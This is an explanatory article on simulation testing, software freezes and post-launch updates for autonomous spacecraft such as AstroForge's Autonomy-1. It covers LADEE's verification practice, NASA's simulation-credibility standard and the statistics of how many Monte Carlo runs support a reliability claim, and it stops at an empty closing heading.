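# Simulation testing before an autonomous system's software is locked for launch, and the right to update it afterwards

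## What it means to lock an autonomous system's software before launch

An autonomous spacecraft chooses its own next action, within limits set by its makers, without waiting for instructions from Earth. Nobody can test it beforehand in the place where it will work, so its makers run its software through thousands or sometimes millions of simulated missions, correct what goes wrong, and at some point stop changing it. Engineers call this point the software freeze. From then on the software is locked, meaning that its code and any numerical weights it has learned from data stay as they were in one stated release. Makers of aircraft, road vehicles and medical devices do much the same under their own rules. The practice leaves open how much the simulated missions prove about the release, and whether anyone should be able to change it after launch.

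Simulation testing before launch and the right to update the software afterwards both matter a great deal for Autonomy-1, a mission that the Californian asteroid-mining company AstroForge announced in September 2026 and plans to launch in 2027. *Without a single command from the ground* (Wall, 2026) reports that the company promises the spacecraft will separate from its rocket and then finish its mission with no command from Earth.

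### Autonomy-1, DeepSpace-2 and Solo

Autonomy-1 will launch on the first flight of Stoke Space's Nova rocket and stay in orbit around Earth. The details come from Футуро's *Компанія з видобутку копалин на астероїдах у 2027 році запустить першу у*, a Ukrainian translation of Wall's report. Matt Gialich, AstroForge's chief executive, describes a deliberately simple goal of sending the spacecraft nothing after separation. The spacecraft will send down scientific data and telemetry (measurements of its own state) so that engineers can follow its decisions. A control system named Solo takes the operator's place. It runs on top of AstroForge's existing flight software, which is deterministic (the same inputs always produce the same outputs) and uses models of the physics.

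Gialich's description of this as a first is not quite right if taken literally, because Sputnik 1 had no command receiver in 1957 and worked as its builders intended. But Sputnik 1 was a radio beacon that required no onboard decisions, while Autonomy-1 will have to run its own functions and scientific instruments.

Solo's first trial should take place on another spacecraft, DeepSpace-2, a 200-kilogram probe that will travel up to 20 million kilometres from Earth to photograph a metallic asteroid. Футуро reports that Solo will run in shadow mode, processing the spacecraft's data and producing decisions that are not carried out. Engineers can then compare what Solo would have done with what the spacecraft did. The trial will expose Solo to real data, including any fault that no simulator contained, but not to the consequences of its own decisions, because other software will steer the spacecraft.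 AFRL, the US Air Force Research Laboratory, has already flown a satellite with the opposite arrangement, in which a neural network was in control and the safety monitors that could have overruled it ran in shadow mode.

AstroForge planned the shadow flight for late 2026, as a passenger on the launch of IM-3, a Moon lander from Intuitive Machines. Foust (2026), in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, reports that IM-3 has slipped into 2027, and NASA's schedule lists it for early that year, according to Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026). AstroForge now gives 2027 for DeepSpace-2 as well. Stoke Space also plans Nova's first flight for early 2027. If both dates hold, AstroForge will have little or perhaps no flight data from Solo when it has to settle the software for Autonomy-1. AstroForge's *DeepSpace-2* puts the asteroid encounter a year after launch,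 but Autonomy-1 has no asteroid to meet and doesn't need data from that part of the flight.

Coverage of Autonomy-1 gives no count of simulated missions and no date for a software freeze. It also leaves unclear whether the spacecraft will have an update path, a technical means of changing code, weights or stored settings after launch. A promise to send nothing does not rule one out, because AstroForge could fit a command receiver and leave it unused. It is also unclear whether Solo contains a learned model whose weights stay fixed in flight.

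*Flight Software at AstroForge*, a post by Gialich that the company dates to October 2025, describes two kinds of simulation used to test DeepSpace-2 above the level of single functions. A software-in-the-loop test simulates everything around the program, including the computer it runs on. For example, the program commands a reaction wheel (a spinning wheel that turns the spacecraft), an emulator responds as the wheel would, and a physics model feeds the resulting motion back through simulated sensors. AstroForge runs several of these tests on every code change before adding it to the main version. A hardware-in-the-loop test uses the actual flight computers and some of the other electronics. AstroForge has one rig for this on DeepSpace-2 and runs automated tests on it a couple of times a day. The cheaper software-in-the-loop tests also cover faults too dangerous to stage on real equipment,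 such as a failing battery. Both kinds of test take place during development. Gialich gives no total of simulated missions and no freeze date, and the post came out eleven months before the announcement of Autonomy-1.

### What runs on board

Flight software means the programs that run on board and control the vehicle. On DeepSpace-2, it runs on four computers. Two slow, radiation-hardened microcontrollers manage power, radios and heaters. Two much faster processors without that hardening handle navigation, propulsion and the camera, and one of them normally stays off as a spare.

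Decision logic is the part of the flight software that determines what the system does next, whether engineers wrote it as rules or a training process produced it from data. Gialich describes a simple rule-based case, DeepSpace-2, which is always in one of several modes and switches between them in response to events or commands. When power runs very low, it shuts down everything except communication, power management and temperature control. Once it has enough power, it moves up to safe mode, in which it turns towards the Sun and gathers as much energy as it can. If power falls below a threshold, it drops back. That threshold is a parameter, a stored value that can be changed to alter the spacecraft's behaviour without changing the code.

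Safe mode shows how much ordinary spacecraft design depends on ground operators. It is generally a minimal state in which a spacecraft maintains its power, temperature and communications while it waits for instructions. Gialich wants DeepSpace-2's radios to keep working when something goes wrong so that operators can diagnose the problem and send a command to fix it. Autonomy-1, as announced, will receive no such commands. If it waited for them in safe mode, it would wait for the rest of the mission, so its on-board software has to recover without help.

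Locked software also needs protection in space, because radiation can flip a stored 1 to a 0 and change a program without anyone editing it. DeepSpace-2 keeps a duplicate of its data and repairs one copy from the other. It also checks its boot loader, the small program that starts all the others, against a digital fingerprint of the version engineers loaded before launch, and overwrites it if the two differ.

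### A command, a parameter and new code

People often speak of "updating" or "controlling" a spacecraft when they mean one of three different acts. With a heater, for example, an operator can send a command to switch it on now, or change the parameter that sets the temperature at which the software switches it on. The team can also replace the code that reads the temperature sensor and works the switch.

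A command uses the existing software, so the simulation results still apply if the simulated missions included such commands. Changing a parameter leaves the code alone but alters every later decision that depends on it, and may give the spacecraft a combination of settings that the simulations didn't cover. Changing the code creates a new release, and the earlier results came from tests of the previous one.

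The three also differ in size. At 20 million kilometres, DeepSpace-2 can send about 1,000 bits per second to the best ground stations available to it. Gialich does not state the upload rate. If it were the same, a 100-byte command would take under a second to send, and a 10-megabyte program about 22 hours. His post shows a format for moving large files in numbered pieces, with a check on each piece and on the whole file. The format allows for uploads as well as downloads, but he does not say whether AstroForge could use it to replace flight code.

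Software is not always easy to distinguish from commands and settings. A long list of timed commands in the spacecraft's memory works much like a small program, and a single parameter can switch on code that has been inactive since launch. A neural network's weights are also stored values, but replacing them can change every decision the network makes, so the definition of locked software covers weights as well as code. It does not cover ordinary parameters, so a spacecraft with locked software may still accept new settings.

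### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a system by checking whether they built it to its specification, and validate it by checking whether the system they specified is right for the mission.

*Spacecraft Test and Integration* (Gialich, 2025) describes how AstroForge tested the solar arrays of Odin, its previous deep-space probe, by carrying the spacecraft outdoors around noon. For more than two weeks, the team got at most five minutes of continuous power and had to stow and redeploy the arrays at each interruption. The panels eventually caught enough sunlight to start the spacecraft, and the test passed. Odin launched in February 2025 and malfunctioned soon after deployment. The company concluded that the arrays had not opened properly, according to isstracker.pl's *AstroForge completes DeepSpace-2 spacecraft*.

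For DeepSpace-2, the engineers improved the test by using lamps that imitate full sunlight. They also changed the design requirements. The arrays now have to supply power even if they never open, and one of the two is enough for the full mission. Better verification of Odin might have exposed a weak mechanism, but it would not have led to the new requirements, because testing against a specification cannot show that a requirement is missing from it.

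A million simulated missions can confirm that a program stays within its stated limits without showing whether those limits suit the real flight.

### Locked models and models that keep learning

Teams often train decision logic through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulated spacecraft and training strengthens whatever earns a higher score. They then copy the finished decision rule out of the training environment and fly the copy. AFRL broadly followed this process to take a reinforcement learning model from the laboratory to orbit.

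A locked copy's weights do not change in flight. Its outputs still vary because its inputs vary, and it may keep a running estimate of its position or battery charge. None of this is learning, because the rule that turns inputs and estimates into actions is still the one tested in the simulated missions.

A model that keeps learning in operation adjusts its own weights in response to new inputs. After the first adjustment, the software in flight is no longer the release that the team tested, and no person has approved the difference. This can happen even if the spacecraft has no update path. A team can also retrain a model on the ground, test it, lock it and send it up as a new release. "Locked" therefore means that the software does not change between releases, and a spacecraft can have both locked software and an update path.

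### Why the decisions have to happen on board

A radio signal takes just under 67 seconds to travel 20 million kilometres. At that distance, an operator sees a problem more than a minute after it happens, and a reply takes more than another minute to reach the spacecraft. The one-way delay to Mars ranges from about 3 to 22 minutes, depending on where the planets are, and a landing there takes about seven. On many dates, the spacecraft has landed or crashed before operators on Earth learn that it has reached the atmosphere. A signal takes only 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, but a lander close to the surface cannot wait even the 2.6 seconds a round trip takes for instructions to avoid a boulder. Firefly's *Spacecraft Autonomy* describes how the company's Moon lander Blue Ghost used cameras and on-board software to make such decisions in real time.

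Contact can also fail altogether. A spacecraft that has just left its rocket is usually tumbling, and the faster it tumbles, the shorter the moments in which its antennas face Earth. For this reason, DeepSpace-2's emergency health report is only 12 bytes long and arrives in 1.2 seconds. With Odin, the difficulty was on Earth. Snowden explains in *Odin't* that AstroForge reached the probe several times on its way out, but had only a minimal chance of reaching it again as its estimate of the probe's position grew less accurate.

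During a landing or a loss of contact, every spacecraft flies on the software it already has, even if its team could have updated it the week before.

Autonomy-1 is unusual here because the signal delay in Earth orbit is a fraction of a second. AstroForge's reason for autonomy is that it wants to run many mining probes at once, which Футуро reports would be difficult and expensive to steer by hand.

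### From woven memory to routine uploads

The computer that guided the Apollo missions to the Moon stored its programs in wires that factory workers threaded through or around tiny magnetic cores. The pattern of threading was the program, so correcting a line meant rethreading the wires. The computer had some 36,000 words of this fixed memory and about 2,000 words that the crew could overwrite. On Apollo 14, in 1971, a faulty switch kept signalling that the crew wanted to abort the landing. Engineers on Earth worked out a few values that would make the landing program ignore the signal, and the astronauts typed them in without changing the fixed code.

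The two Voyager probes launched in 1977 with rewritable memory, which let engineers change their software between planets. Before Voyager 2 flew past Uranus in 1986, engineers reprogrammed one of its computers to compress images. The Jupiter probe Galileo needed more drastic changes after its main antenna failed to open in 1991, and new software let it send the mission's data through a much smaller one. Those updates were improvised or made to rescue a mission, but the one for the Mars rover Curiosity was planned. Within days of its landing in 2012, its team replaced the flight and landing software with software suited to driving.

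Operators now upload machine-learning models after launch too. Advanced Space sent a model for classifying navigation anomalies to CAPSTONE, a small lunar satellite that had already completed its primary mission (Advanced Space, 2024). NASA built ASTRA, an autonomy program for a commercial satellite, so that engineers could replace versions and add abilities during a mission that might last more than two years.

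### Three choices

A team can launch with no way to update the software, so the system runs the same release for its whole life. It can build an update path but reserve it for exceptional cases, such as a fault that threatens the mission. Or it can plan to update routinely, as the ASTRA project did. Some satellite fleet operators update about once a week. If AstroForge keeps its promise, it will not update Autonomy-1's software after launch, even if it has a way to do so.

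The team has to decide before launch whether it will be able to update the software afterwards. An update path needs a receiver, spare memory and a loader that can start a different version, and nobody can add those once the spacecraft has left.

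## Building a simulator whose results can be trusted

A simulator for flight software is a large program with its own bugs, and its builders often have to start before the spacecraft's design is finished. NASA's LADEE, a small orbiter that studied the thin atmosphere and dust around the Moon, is a useful case because its flight software lead, Gundy-Burlet, described the work before launch in *Validation and Verification of LADEE Models and Software*. The team chose model-based development. Engineers drew the control logic as diagrams in Simulink, a commercial program for simulating systems that change over time, and ran the diagrams against a simulated spacecraft. Once the logic worked, a code generator turned it into C code for the flight computer. The engineer who designed a control method no longer had to explain it to a programmer, which removed one chance of misunderstanding.

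### Stating the requirement

The team has to state each requirement in terms a computer can check, such as "the simulated lander touches down at less than 2 metres per second" instead of "the simulated lander lands safely". The team also has to state the operating domain, the set of conditions in which the requirement must hold, such as the steepest slope the lander may meet. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a run failed because of a defect or because it put the lander in a situation it never had to handle.

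LADEE's team wrote its requirements with tests in mind. Gundy-Burlet warns that projects often copy so many design details into their requirements that the few that matter for performance get lost. Her team kept the design in separate documents. It wrote one set of requirements for the integrated flight software and another for subsystems such as attitude control, which keeps the spacecraft pointing the right way.

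### Models and dispersions

Like AstroForge's simulator, LADEE's fed the effects of each command back to the flight software through simulated sensors. It modelled motion, temperature, electrical power, propulsion and the effects of the surroundings. The team gave it enough detail to develop and test the flight software, but Gundy-Burlet notes that they never intended it as an authoritative source on the vehicle's behaviour. A simulator like this can expose a wrong switch between modes but may be too crude to predict how much propellant a manoeuvre will use.

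Many values in the models are uncertain. An engine rated at 1,000 newtons, for example, may deliver 990. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the computer draws a new value for each uncertain input in every run. The range and distribution it draws from are called that input's dispersion. Ideally, engineers take dispersions from repeated measurements, such as a series of engine firings. Failing that, they use manufacturing tolerances or an expert's guess. Inputs that vary together must be drawn together. If cold propellant lowers both tank pressure and thrust, drawing them independently will produce too few runs in which both are low.

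A Monte Carlo simulation can only draw values from the distributions it is given, so any input that nobody thought to vary stays the same however many runs there are. NASA's *Monte Carlo Simulation* therefore overstates what the method can do when it credits it with identifying all the possible outcomes.

### Faults and pass criteria

Ordinary variation in the inputs won't make a valve jam, so engineers also inject faults. LADEE's simulator had hooks that let a test script make a simulated part fail. The scenarios included out-of-range temperatures and stuck thrusters. For each fault, the team listed the signals that should reveal it, the response they expected from the flight software, and the timing. A program then searched the logs for the period when all the signals were present and checked whether the response followed soon enough.

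This check was harder in safe mode, because LADEE sent less telemetry and the record of the triggering signals could be missing. If the record was missing but the expected response appeared, the team passed the test and marked it as a demonstration only. The hooks covered only faults the team thought software could correct. This was a reasonable use of limited time, but it left out any fault the team wrongly thought software could not correct.

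The pass criteria were programs too, because nobody could read all the telemetry by eye. For a pointing requirement, a script took the largest error from every relevant scenario and test bed and compared it with the limit. Other scripts checked the order of events, such as whether a function switched off when the spacecraft entered a particular mode. Some of the reported failures were false alarms, partly because the clocks of the flight processor and the simulator drifted apart, so an engineer had to look at the data to tell whether a failure was real. In many early cases, the mode logic was wrong.

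### Checking the simulator against measurements

LADEE's team tested the simulator as well as the flight software. They compared the simulator's results with separate analyses, similar simulations or tests of the spacecraft, and recorded each model's assumptions and the range over which it was acceptable. A measurement on the spacecraft is the best check, because an analysis or another simulation may repeat the simulator's mistake.

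LADEE's reviewers also found about 750 defects without running any software, in about 1,150 hours of formal inspections.

### From a workstation to flight hardware

The cheapest level of testing uses only software. The LADEE team ran its Simulink models on a workstation to develop control methods, try out requirements and test individual units. An ordinary computer can often run these simulations faster than real time, and a team can run many copies at once. But these runs don't show whether the finished code will run fast enough on a flight computer, which is usually much slower.

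At the next level, LADEE's team ran the generated code on inexpensive processors similar to the one that would fly. These tests showed whether the separately written parts of the software worked together and met their deadlines, and how communication delays affected control. For example, if the software corrects the spacecraft's rotation ten times a second but each sensor reading arrives a tenth of a second late, each correction responds to a rotation that has already changed and may push the spacecraft too far. A simulation that delivers every reading instantly would hide this problem.

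Hardware-in-the-loop tests came next, using engineering units of the flight electronics. Gundy-Burlet writes that these gave definitive answers about how the integrated system performed and how much of the computer's resources it used. NASA's Software Engineering Handbook lists memory conflicts and badly handled interrupts (signals that make a processor pause its current task) among the problems that often appear only on the real platform. It requires project managers to validate software on the target platform or in a high-fidelity simulation, and recommends the real platform where possible. Its examples include Mars Observer, a probe lost in 1993, whose fault protection nobody had tested on the flight spacecraft.

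LADEE's engineers also put a unit of the flight electronics in a portable case and took it to where other groups were building instruments and subsystems. Connecting the real devices early exposed defects and cleared up ambiguities in the interface documents. Where the team had skipped this test, critical defects turned up during spacecraft integration and had to be fixed quickly.

Testing on real electronics is slower than testing in software alone, because the electronics run in real time. If a simulated landing takes an hour, one hardware rig running day and night can complete 24 a day and would need 114 years for a million. A thousand processor cores, each running the simulation at ten times real speed, would finish the million in just over four days. It makes sense to run the large random campaigns in software alone and repeat selected cases on the hardware. If a case gives different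 results on the two, the software simulation is probably missing something.

LADEE launched in September 2013. During its first checks in space, its fault protection switched off the reaction wheels, although nothing was wrong with them. The software was correctly applying protective limits that engineers had chosen before launch. Operators disabled the limits responsible, and the orbiter completed its mission.

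### Griffin-1's simulated landing

An end-to-end mission run adds the people and equipment on the ground. Astrobotic's *Integrated Griffin-1 simulation sticks the landing!* describes one for Griffin-1, a cargo lander bound for the Moon's south polar region. The flight software ran on a flatsat, a test platform that holds engineering models of the spacecraft's electronics. A simulator modelled the rest of the lander, including its valves and sensors, as well as the physics of the descent. A radio of the same design as the flight unit linked the flatsat to the company's mission control centre, where operators practised the descent, from planning the manoeuvres to regaining contact from the surface. Unlike a test of the software alone, this kind of test can expose a confusing procedure or a command that operators send too late.

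With the same flatsat, Astrobotic also simulated a landing in which two more computing systems ran live for the first time. One works out the lander's position by comparing camera images with the terrain, and the other detects hazards in lidar scans (distance measurements made with a laser). In earlier tests, the engineers had replaced both with statistical models. Such a model typically adds a random error to the lander's true position from the simulator. It is fast and good enough for testing the steering, but it doesn't process images, so it can't reproduce errors such as mistaking a shadow for a crater.

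The images and scans in the live test came from LunaRay, Astrobotic's own software for simulating views of the lunar surface, so the test was only as realistic as LunaRay's terrain and lighting. The company reports a successful soft landing but does not say how many runs it made. One success shows that the parts can work together, but it is little evidence of how often they would fail.

Griffin-1 has not yet landed on the Moon, so there is no real landing to compare with its simulated ones. NASA ordered more ground testing of the lander in 2022, which delayed the mission to November 2024, according to Spaceflight Now's *Astrobotic delays Griffin-1 Moon mission to NET July 2026* (2025). The launch later slipped to July 2026 at the earliest, then to the end of that year. By mid-October, the lander had completed its environmental tests at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and returned to Pittsburgh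 for final assembly, as Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026) reports. In one of those tests, engineers spun the lander on a table to measure its mass properties, which affect how it turns when a thruster fires. Measurements like these can replace design estimates in a landing simulator.

In mid-November the official target for Griffin-1's launch was still late 2026. But sorae's *月着陸船「グリフィン1」、打ち上げは2027年1月以降に延期か* (2026), a Japanese report, cites a NASA official's October slides that listed January 2027 as the earliest date.

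### Grading a simulator

NASA has a common scale for judging how far to trust a simulation. It developed the scale in response to a 2004 report that followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current version is in NASA-STD-7009B, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024). The scale has five factors for how well the developers built the model and six for how well the users applied it to a particular question. Each factor gets a level from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. A model must meet every condition of a level to reach it.

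Suppose a team has modelled the thrust of a new lander's engine, using records from test firings of a similar engine in a vacuum chamber. It now wants to use the model to predict touchdown speed. The grades might look like this:

| Factor | Evidence in the example | Level |
|---|---|---|
| **Building the model** | | |
| Data pedigree | All data come from the firing records, and the important values are accurate enough | 3 |
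| Verification | Documented tests cover every feature, and most of the important numerical errors are within limits | 2 |
| Validation | Predicted thrust matches the similar engine's at full and half throttle | 2 |
| Technical review | Project colleagues held a formal review | 2 |
| Process management | The team has a formally approved process and controls versions of the model | 2 |
| **Using the model** | | |
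| Use assessment | The model suits the purpose, but nobody has used it for a landing before | 1 |
| Input pedigree | Formal documents support most of the tank pressures and temperatures, with estimated uncertainties | 2 |
| Uncertainty | A Monte Carlo simulation carries all known uncertainties through to most results | 3 |
| Robustness | The team knows the effect of 6 of the 20 inputs, including the most important, but of no combinations | 2 |
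| Technical review | Project colleagues held a formal review | 2 |
| Process management | Informal notes record who ran which version | 1 |

Knowing the effect of 30 per cent of the inputs meets one requirement for level 3 in robustness, but that level also requires knowing the effects of some combinations. Under the no-partial-credit rule, meeting only the first requirement does not earn level 3.

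The team could raise validation to level 3 by firing the lander's own engine in a vacuum chamber across most of its throttle range. Level 4 requires either measurements on the real system in its operating environment, across the whole domain of operation, or a match with a more detailed model that has itself reached level 4. Reaching level 4 is close to impossible for a new lunar lander before its first flight.

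The team should not report an average of 2, because NASA advises against combining the grades and a good review doesn't make up for missing measurements. Each project sets its own thresholds, which NASA's technical authority must approve. The standard binds a project only where its directives or contracts require it. A team that builds its model with a general-purpose package such as Simulink has to assess the package as well as the model, and NASA notes that the package sometimes gets too little attention. NASA's revised companion handbook (2026) adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

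The validation grade also depends on what the project accepts as a match. At minimum, the standard requires some overlap between the uncertainty range of the model's result and that of the measurement. An imprecise measurement has a wider range that is easier to overlap, so a poor experiment can make a model look more accurate than a careful experiment would. The project has to set a stricter criterion for the comparison to be good evidence of the model's accuracy.

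### How a campaign can mislead

The most deceptive errors are those the simulator and the flight software share. Suppose a lander measures its speed with a radar, and the drawing misstates the radar's mounting angle by 2 degrees. During a descent at 50 metres per second, the flight software will calculate that the lander is drifting sideways at about 1.7 metres per second, and will steer to cancel a drift that doesn't exist. If the simulator takes its angle from the same drawing, the two errors cancel, and no number of simulated landings will reveal the mistake. The problem is worse if the team also trained decision logic in that simulator, because the training relied on the same wrong angle.

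If the simulated navigation errors look like pure random noise with no steady offset, the simulator and flight software may share an assumption, because real instruments nearly always have some offset. Engineers can test for this by changing the angle in the simulator alone. If the landing stays perfect, the flight software is probably reading the angle from the same file. LADEE's team modelled its flight software and spacecraft separately, which helps, but both models can still contain the same wrong number if it came from one incorrect document. Connecting equipment built by another group, as the team did with its portable test unit, is a stronger check.

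Dispersions that are too narrow make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a landing fails whenever the altitude reading is wrong by more than 3 metres, and the team assumes the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre. About 0.27 per cent of simulated landings will then fail. If the true standard deviation is 2 metres, 13.4 per cent of real landings will fail, about fifty times as many. Running more simulations would make the 0.27 per cent estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the true rate.

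If the assumed dispersions are too small, too many real measurements will fall in the outer part of the simulated range or beyond it. With the assumed 1-metre standard deviation, about one test reading in twenty should be wrong by more than 2 metres, but with the true standard deviation, about six in twenty will be. If the team has no measurements yet, it can double the doubtful dispersions and run the campaign again. If failures then rise sharply, the original result depended on a guess.

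Injecting faults one at a time can hide conflicts between the responses to them. A spacecraft might have two star trackers, cameras that work out its orientation from the stars. If tracker A fails, the software switches to tracker B. If power runs low, it switches tracker B off to save energy. Each response passes its own test, but if tracker A fails while power is low, the spacecraft loses both trackers. With 50 possible faults, testing each one once takes 50 runs, but testing every pair takes 1,225, and more if the team varies the order and timing of the faults.

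If no test run has two faults active at once, that is an obvious warning sign that the testing is incomplete. To find the pairs that matter most, engineers can list the devices that each fault response relies on or switches off. In this example, tracker B would appear under both responses, so the team should run those two faults together, in either order.

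## How many simulated runs are enough

Locked software with no random elements always gives the same output for the same inputs, so its chance of failing comes from the inputs. Some combinations of wind, sensor error and timing make a given release fail, and nobody knows beforehand whether a mission will include one of them. If each simulated mission draws its inputs from the same distributions as the real mission, the release has a fixed probability of failing a run, usually written p. The number of runs a team needs depends on how small p has to be and how sure the team wants to be of that.

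### When every run passes

If a release fails each run with probability p, it passes n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A release that fails one run in a hundred on average has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 runs, so passing 100 is weak evidence that the failure rate is lower than that. Its chance of passing 300 is only 4.9 per cent.

To turn this into a rule, the team picks a small number α, the chance it will tolerate of passing a release that is too unreliable. It then makes n large enough that

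(1 − p)^n ≤ α

Suppose a release with a failure probability of p or more would have at most a chance α of passing n simulated runs. If all n runs pass, the team can claim a failure probability below p with confidence 1 − α. For small p, this bound is very close to −ln(α) divided by n. At 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is 2.996, so engineers remember the bound as "3 divided by n". A thousand clean runs support a bound of about 3 in a thousand, and a million support about 3 in a million.

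Confidence here describes the test procedure, not the probability that this release meets the bound. That probability also depends on what the team had reason to believe before the campaign.

The rule also requires the runs to be independent. If a million simulated landings use only 1,000 different terrain maps, the campaign has only 1,000 samples for failures caused by terrain, and its bound on the rate of those failures is 3 in a thousand. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

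For Griffin-1, Astrobotic runs more than 1,500 automated software-in-the-loop tests at every code update, according to Oxford (2025). If these were independent random landings and all passed, the 3/n bound on the failure rate would be 0.2 per cent. If engineers picked the cases to cover particular terrain and lighting, the tests may be better at catching bugs, but the 3/n rule doesn't apply.

### A launch-vehicle requirement

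NASA often states launch vehicle requirements statistically. Hanson and Beard, in *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification*, describe the usual wording, which requires a Monte Carlo simulation to show that the vehicle meets a limit in at least a stated percentage of cases, with 10 per cent consumer risk. Consumer risk is the chance that a system passes a finite set of runs even though it fails its requirement, so a 10 per cent risk means 90 per cent confidence.

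A common required success rate is 99.865 per cent, the share of a normal distribution that lies below three standard deviations above the mean. The permitted failure probability is then 0.135 per cent. With p = 0.00135 and α = 0.10, the zero-failure rule gives 1,705 runs.

The team can also allow some failures. If it allows k of them, it adds up the probabilities of seeing 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k failures in n runs, and makes n large enough that the total is at most α:

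Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j) ≤ α

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n runs fail. Hanson and Beard's results for the 99.865 per cent requirement are below, with the average number of failures for a vehicle that exactly meets it.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Average failures at exactly 0.135% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,705 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2,880 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 3,941 | 5.3 |
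| 10 | 11,410 | 15.4 |

Two failures in 2,000 runs do not show that a vehicle meets a failure limit of 0.135 per cent. The observed rate is 0.1 per cent, but a vehicle whose true failure rate was exactly at the limit would have two or fewer failures in 2,000 runs about half the time.

The team has to choose its row of the table before it starts. If it plans for 1,705 clean runs, sees one failure, and carries on to 2,880 in the hope of using the second row, a bad vehicle gets two chances to pass, and the consumer risk rises from 10 per cent to nearly 15. Fixing the fault and continuing the count is a different problem, because the fix creates a new release.

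Small campaigns also often reject good designs. A vehicle with half the permitted failure probability has only a 32 per cent chance of passing 1,705 runs without a failure. Statisticians call the chance of rejecting a good product producer risk. Hanson and Beard work through a looser requirement, which permits failure in 0.27 per cent of runs, for a vehicle that fails in 0.20 per cent. With 2,000 runs and 2 failures allowed, the test rejects this acceptable vehicle about 75 per cent of the time. With 20,000 runs and 44 failures allowed, it does so about 25 per cent of the time, and with 200,000 runs almost never. The consumer risk is 10 per cent throughout, so the benefit of the extra runs is a lower chance of a needless redesign. Hanson and Beard warn that these statistics are correct only if the models and dispersions are right.

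### Estimating a worst case

Engineers often need a number to design for, such as the highest touchdown speed a lander's legs must survive. A count of passes and failures doesn't give them that number, but they can get it from the same runs by sorting the results. The sorted values are called order statistics.

Suppose the engineers want a speed that at least 99.865 per cent of landings will stay below. They make 1,705 runs and take the highest speed. This will be too low only if every run fell below the true 99.865 per cent level, and the chance of that is 0.99865^1705, or 10 per cent. With 2,880 runs, they can take the second-highest speed at the same risk. The method works for any distribution, so the engineers don't need to know its shape.

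For campaigns between those sizes, Hanson and Beard interpolate. With 2,000 runs, the estimate lies 0.749 of the way from the second-highest value to the highest. If those values are 1.80 and 1.92 metres per second, the design speed is 1.89. A spreadsheet's percentile function would usually give too low a figure, with considerable consumer risk.

Order statistics use only the few most extreme values and ignore the rest of the results. They also can't give a one-in-a-million speed from 2,000 runs. For that, engineers have to fit a curve to the results and extend it far beyond the most extreme one, and the answer depends heavily on which curve they choose.

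### Uncertainties that shrink before launch

Even with enough runs, a campaign can estimate the wrong risk if it averages over uncertainties that the team will resolve at different times. Suppose one rocket in a hundred gets a weak engine and then fails 10 per cent of its flights, while the others never fail. A simulation that draws the engine at random will fail in 0.1 per cent of runs, and the design meets its requirement. But the team will fire each engine on a test stand before launch, and if the test shows that an engine is weak, the risk for that rocket is 10 per cent.

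Hanson and Beard separate uncertainties by when they become known. Engineers can measure engine performance and the weight of the parts once they have a particular vehicle. They learn the temperature and most of the wind on launch day, when they can still decide not to launch. Other quantities stay unknown until the flight.

For NASA's Ares I rocket, engineers built several fixed vehicle models to cover the uncertainties that would be settled before launch day, including a heavy, slow model and a light, fast one. The slow rocket had to deliver its payload in the coldest month, when its solid motor burned slowest, and the fast one had to survive the loads and heating of a summer launch. Within each set of runs, the engineers randomly varied only the uncertainties that would remain on launch day. Each combination of vehicle, month and destination needs its own runs, so the total grows quickly.

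Some unknowns, such as how strongly the air pitches the rocket up or down, have a single true value that barely changes between flights. If that value is bad, it will be bad on every flight. Hanson and Beard include such values in the random draws when testing flight control, but advise engineers to vary them one at a time as well, to check that the vehicle can tolerate the bad end of each range.

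### One failure in a billion hours

The target for civil airliners is far stricter than 99.865 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote it as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. This is less extreme than it sounds, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

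If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than λ, this chance has to fall to 0.05, which means λT must be about 3. If λ is one failure per billion hours, T is about three billion hours, or 342,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testing one copy would take over 1.1 million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

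Butler and Finelli then looked for ways around the problem, such as fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In an earlier experiment, the probability that a small program failed on a given input dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. They fitted a trend to these figures and extended it to the level a flight control system would need. Reaching that level would require removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Estimates for the other five programs in the experiment ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini show the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where a twelvefold increase in testing time raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up early, and each remaining bug may take thousands of years to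 appear.

Engineers might also try to shorten testing through redundancy, by having two teams write separate versions of a program. But experiments have shown that separate versions fail together more often than they would by coincidence. Programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. Even if each version is known to fail once in 100,000 hours, engineers can't calculate how often both fail together from those rates alone. To find out, they would have to test the whole system for as long as they would without redundancy.

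Faster computers have weakened part of the 1993 case. A million processor cores, each running a simulation at ten times real speed, could complete three billion simulated hours in less than two weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very long simulated tests have become feasible. They think other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment is right and whether the oracle, the program that judges each run, can be trusted. If the oracle can't detect a certain kind of failure, it will record every such failure as a pass, and a longer campaign will add more false passes.

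### What earlier evidence can add

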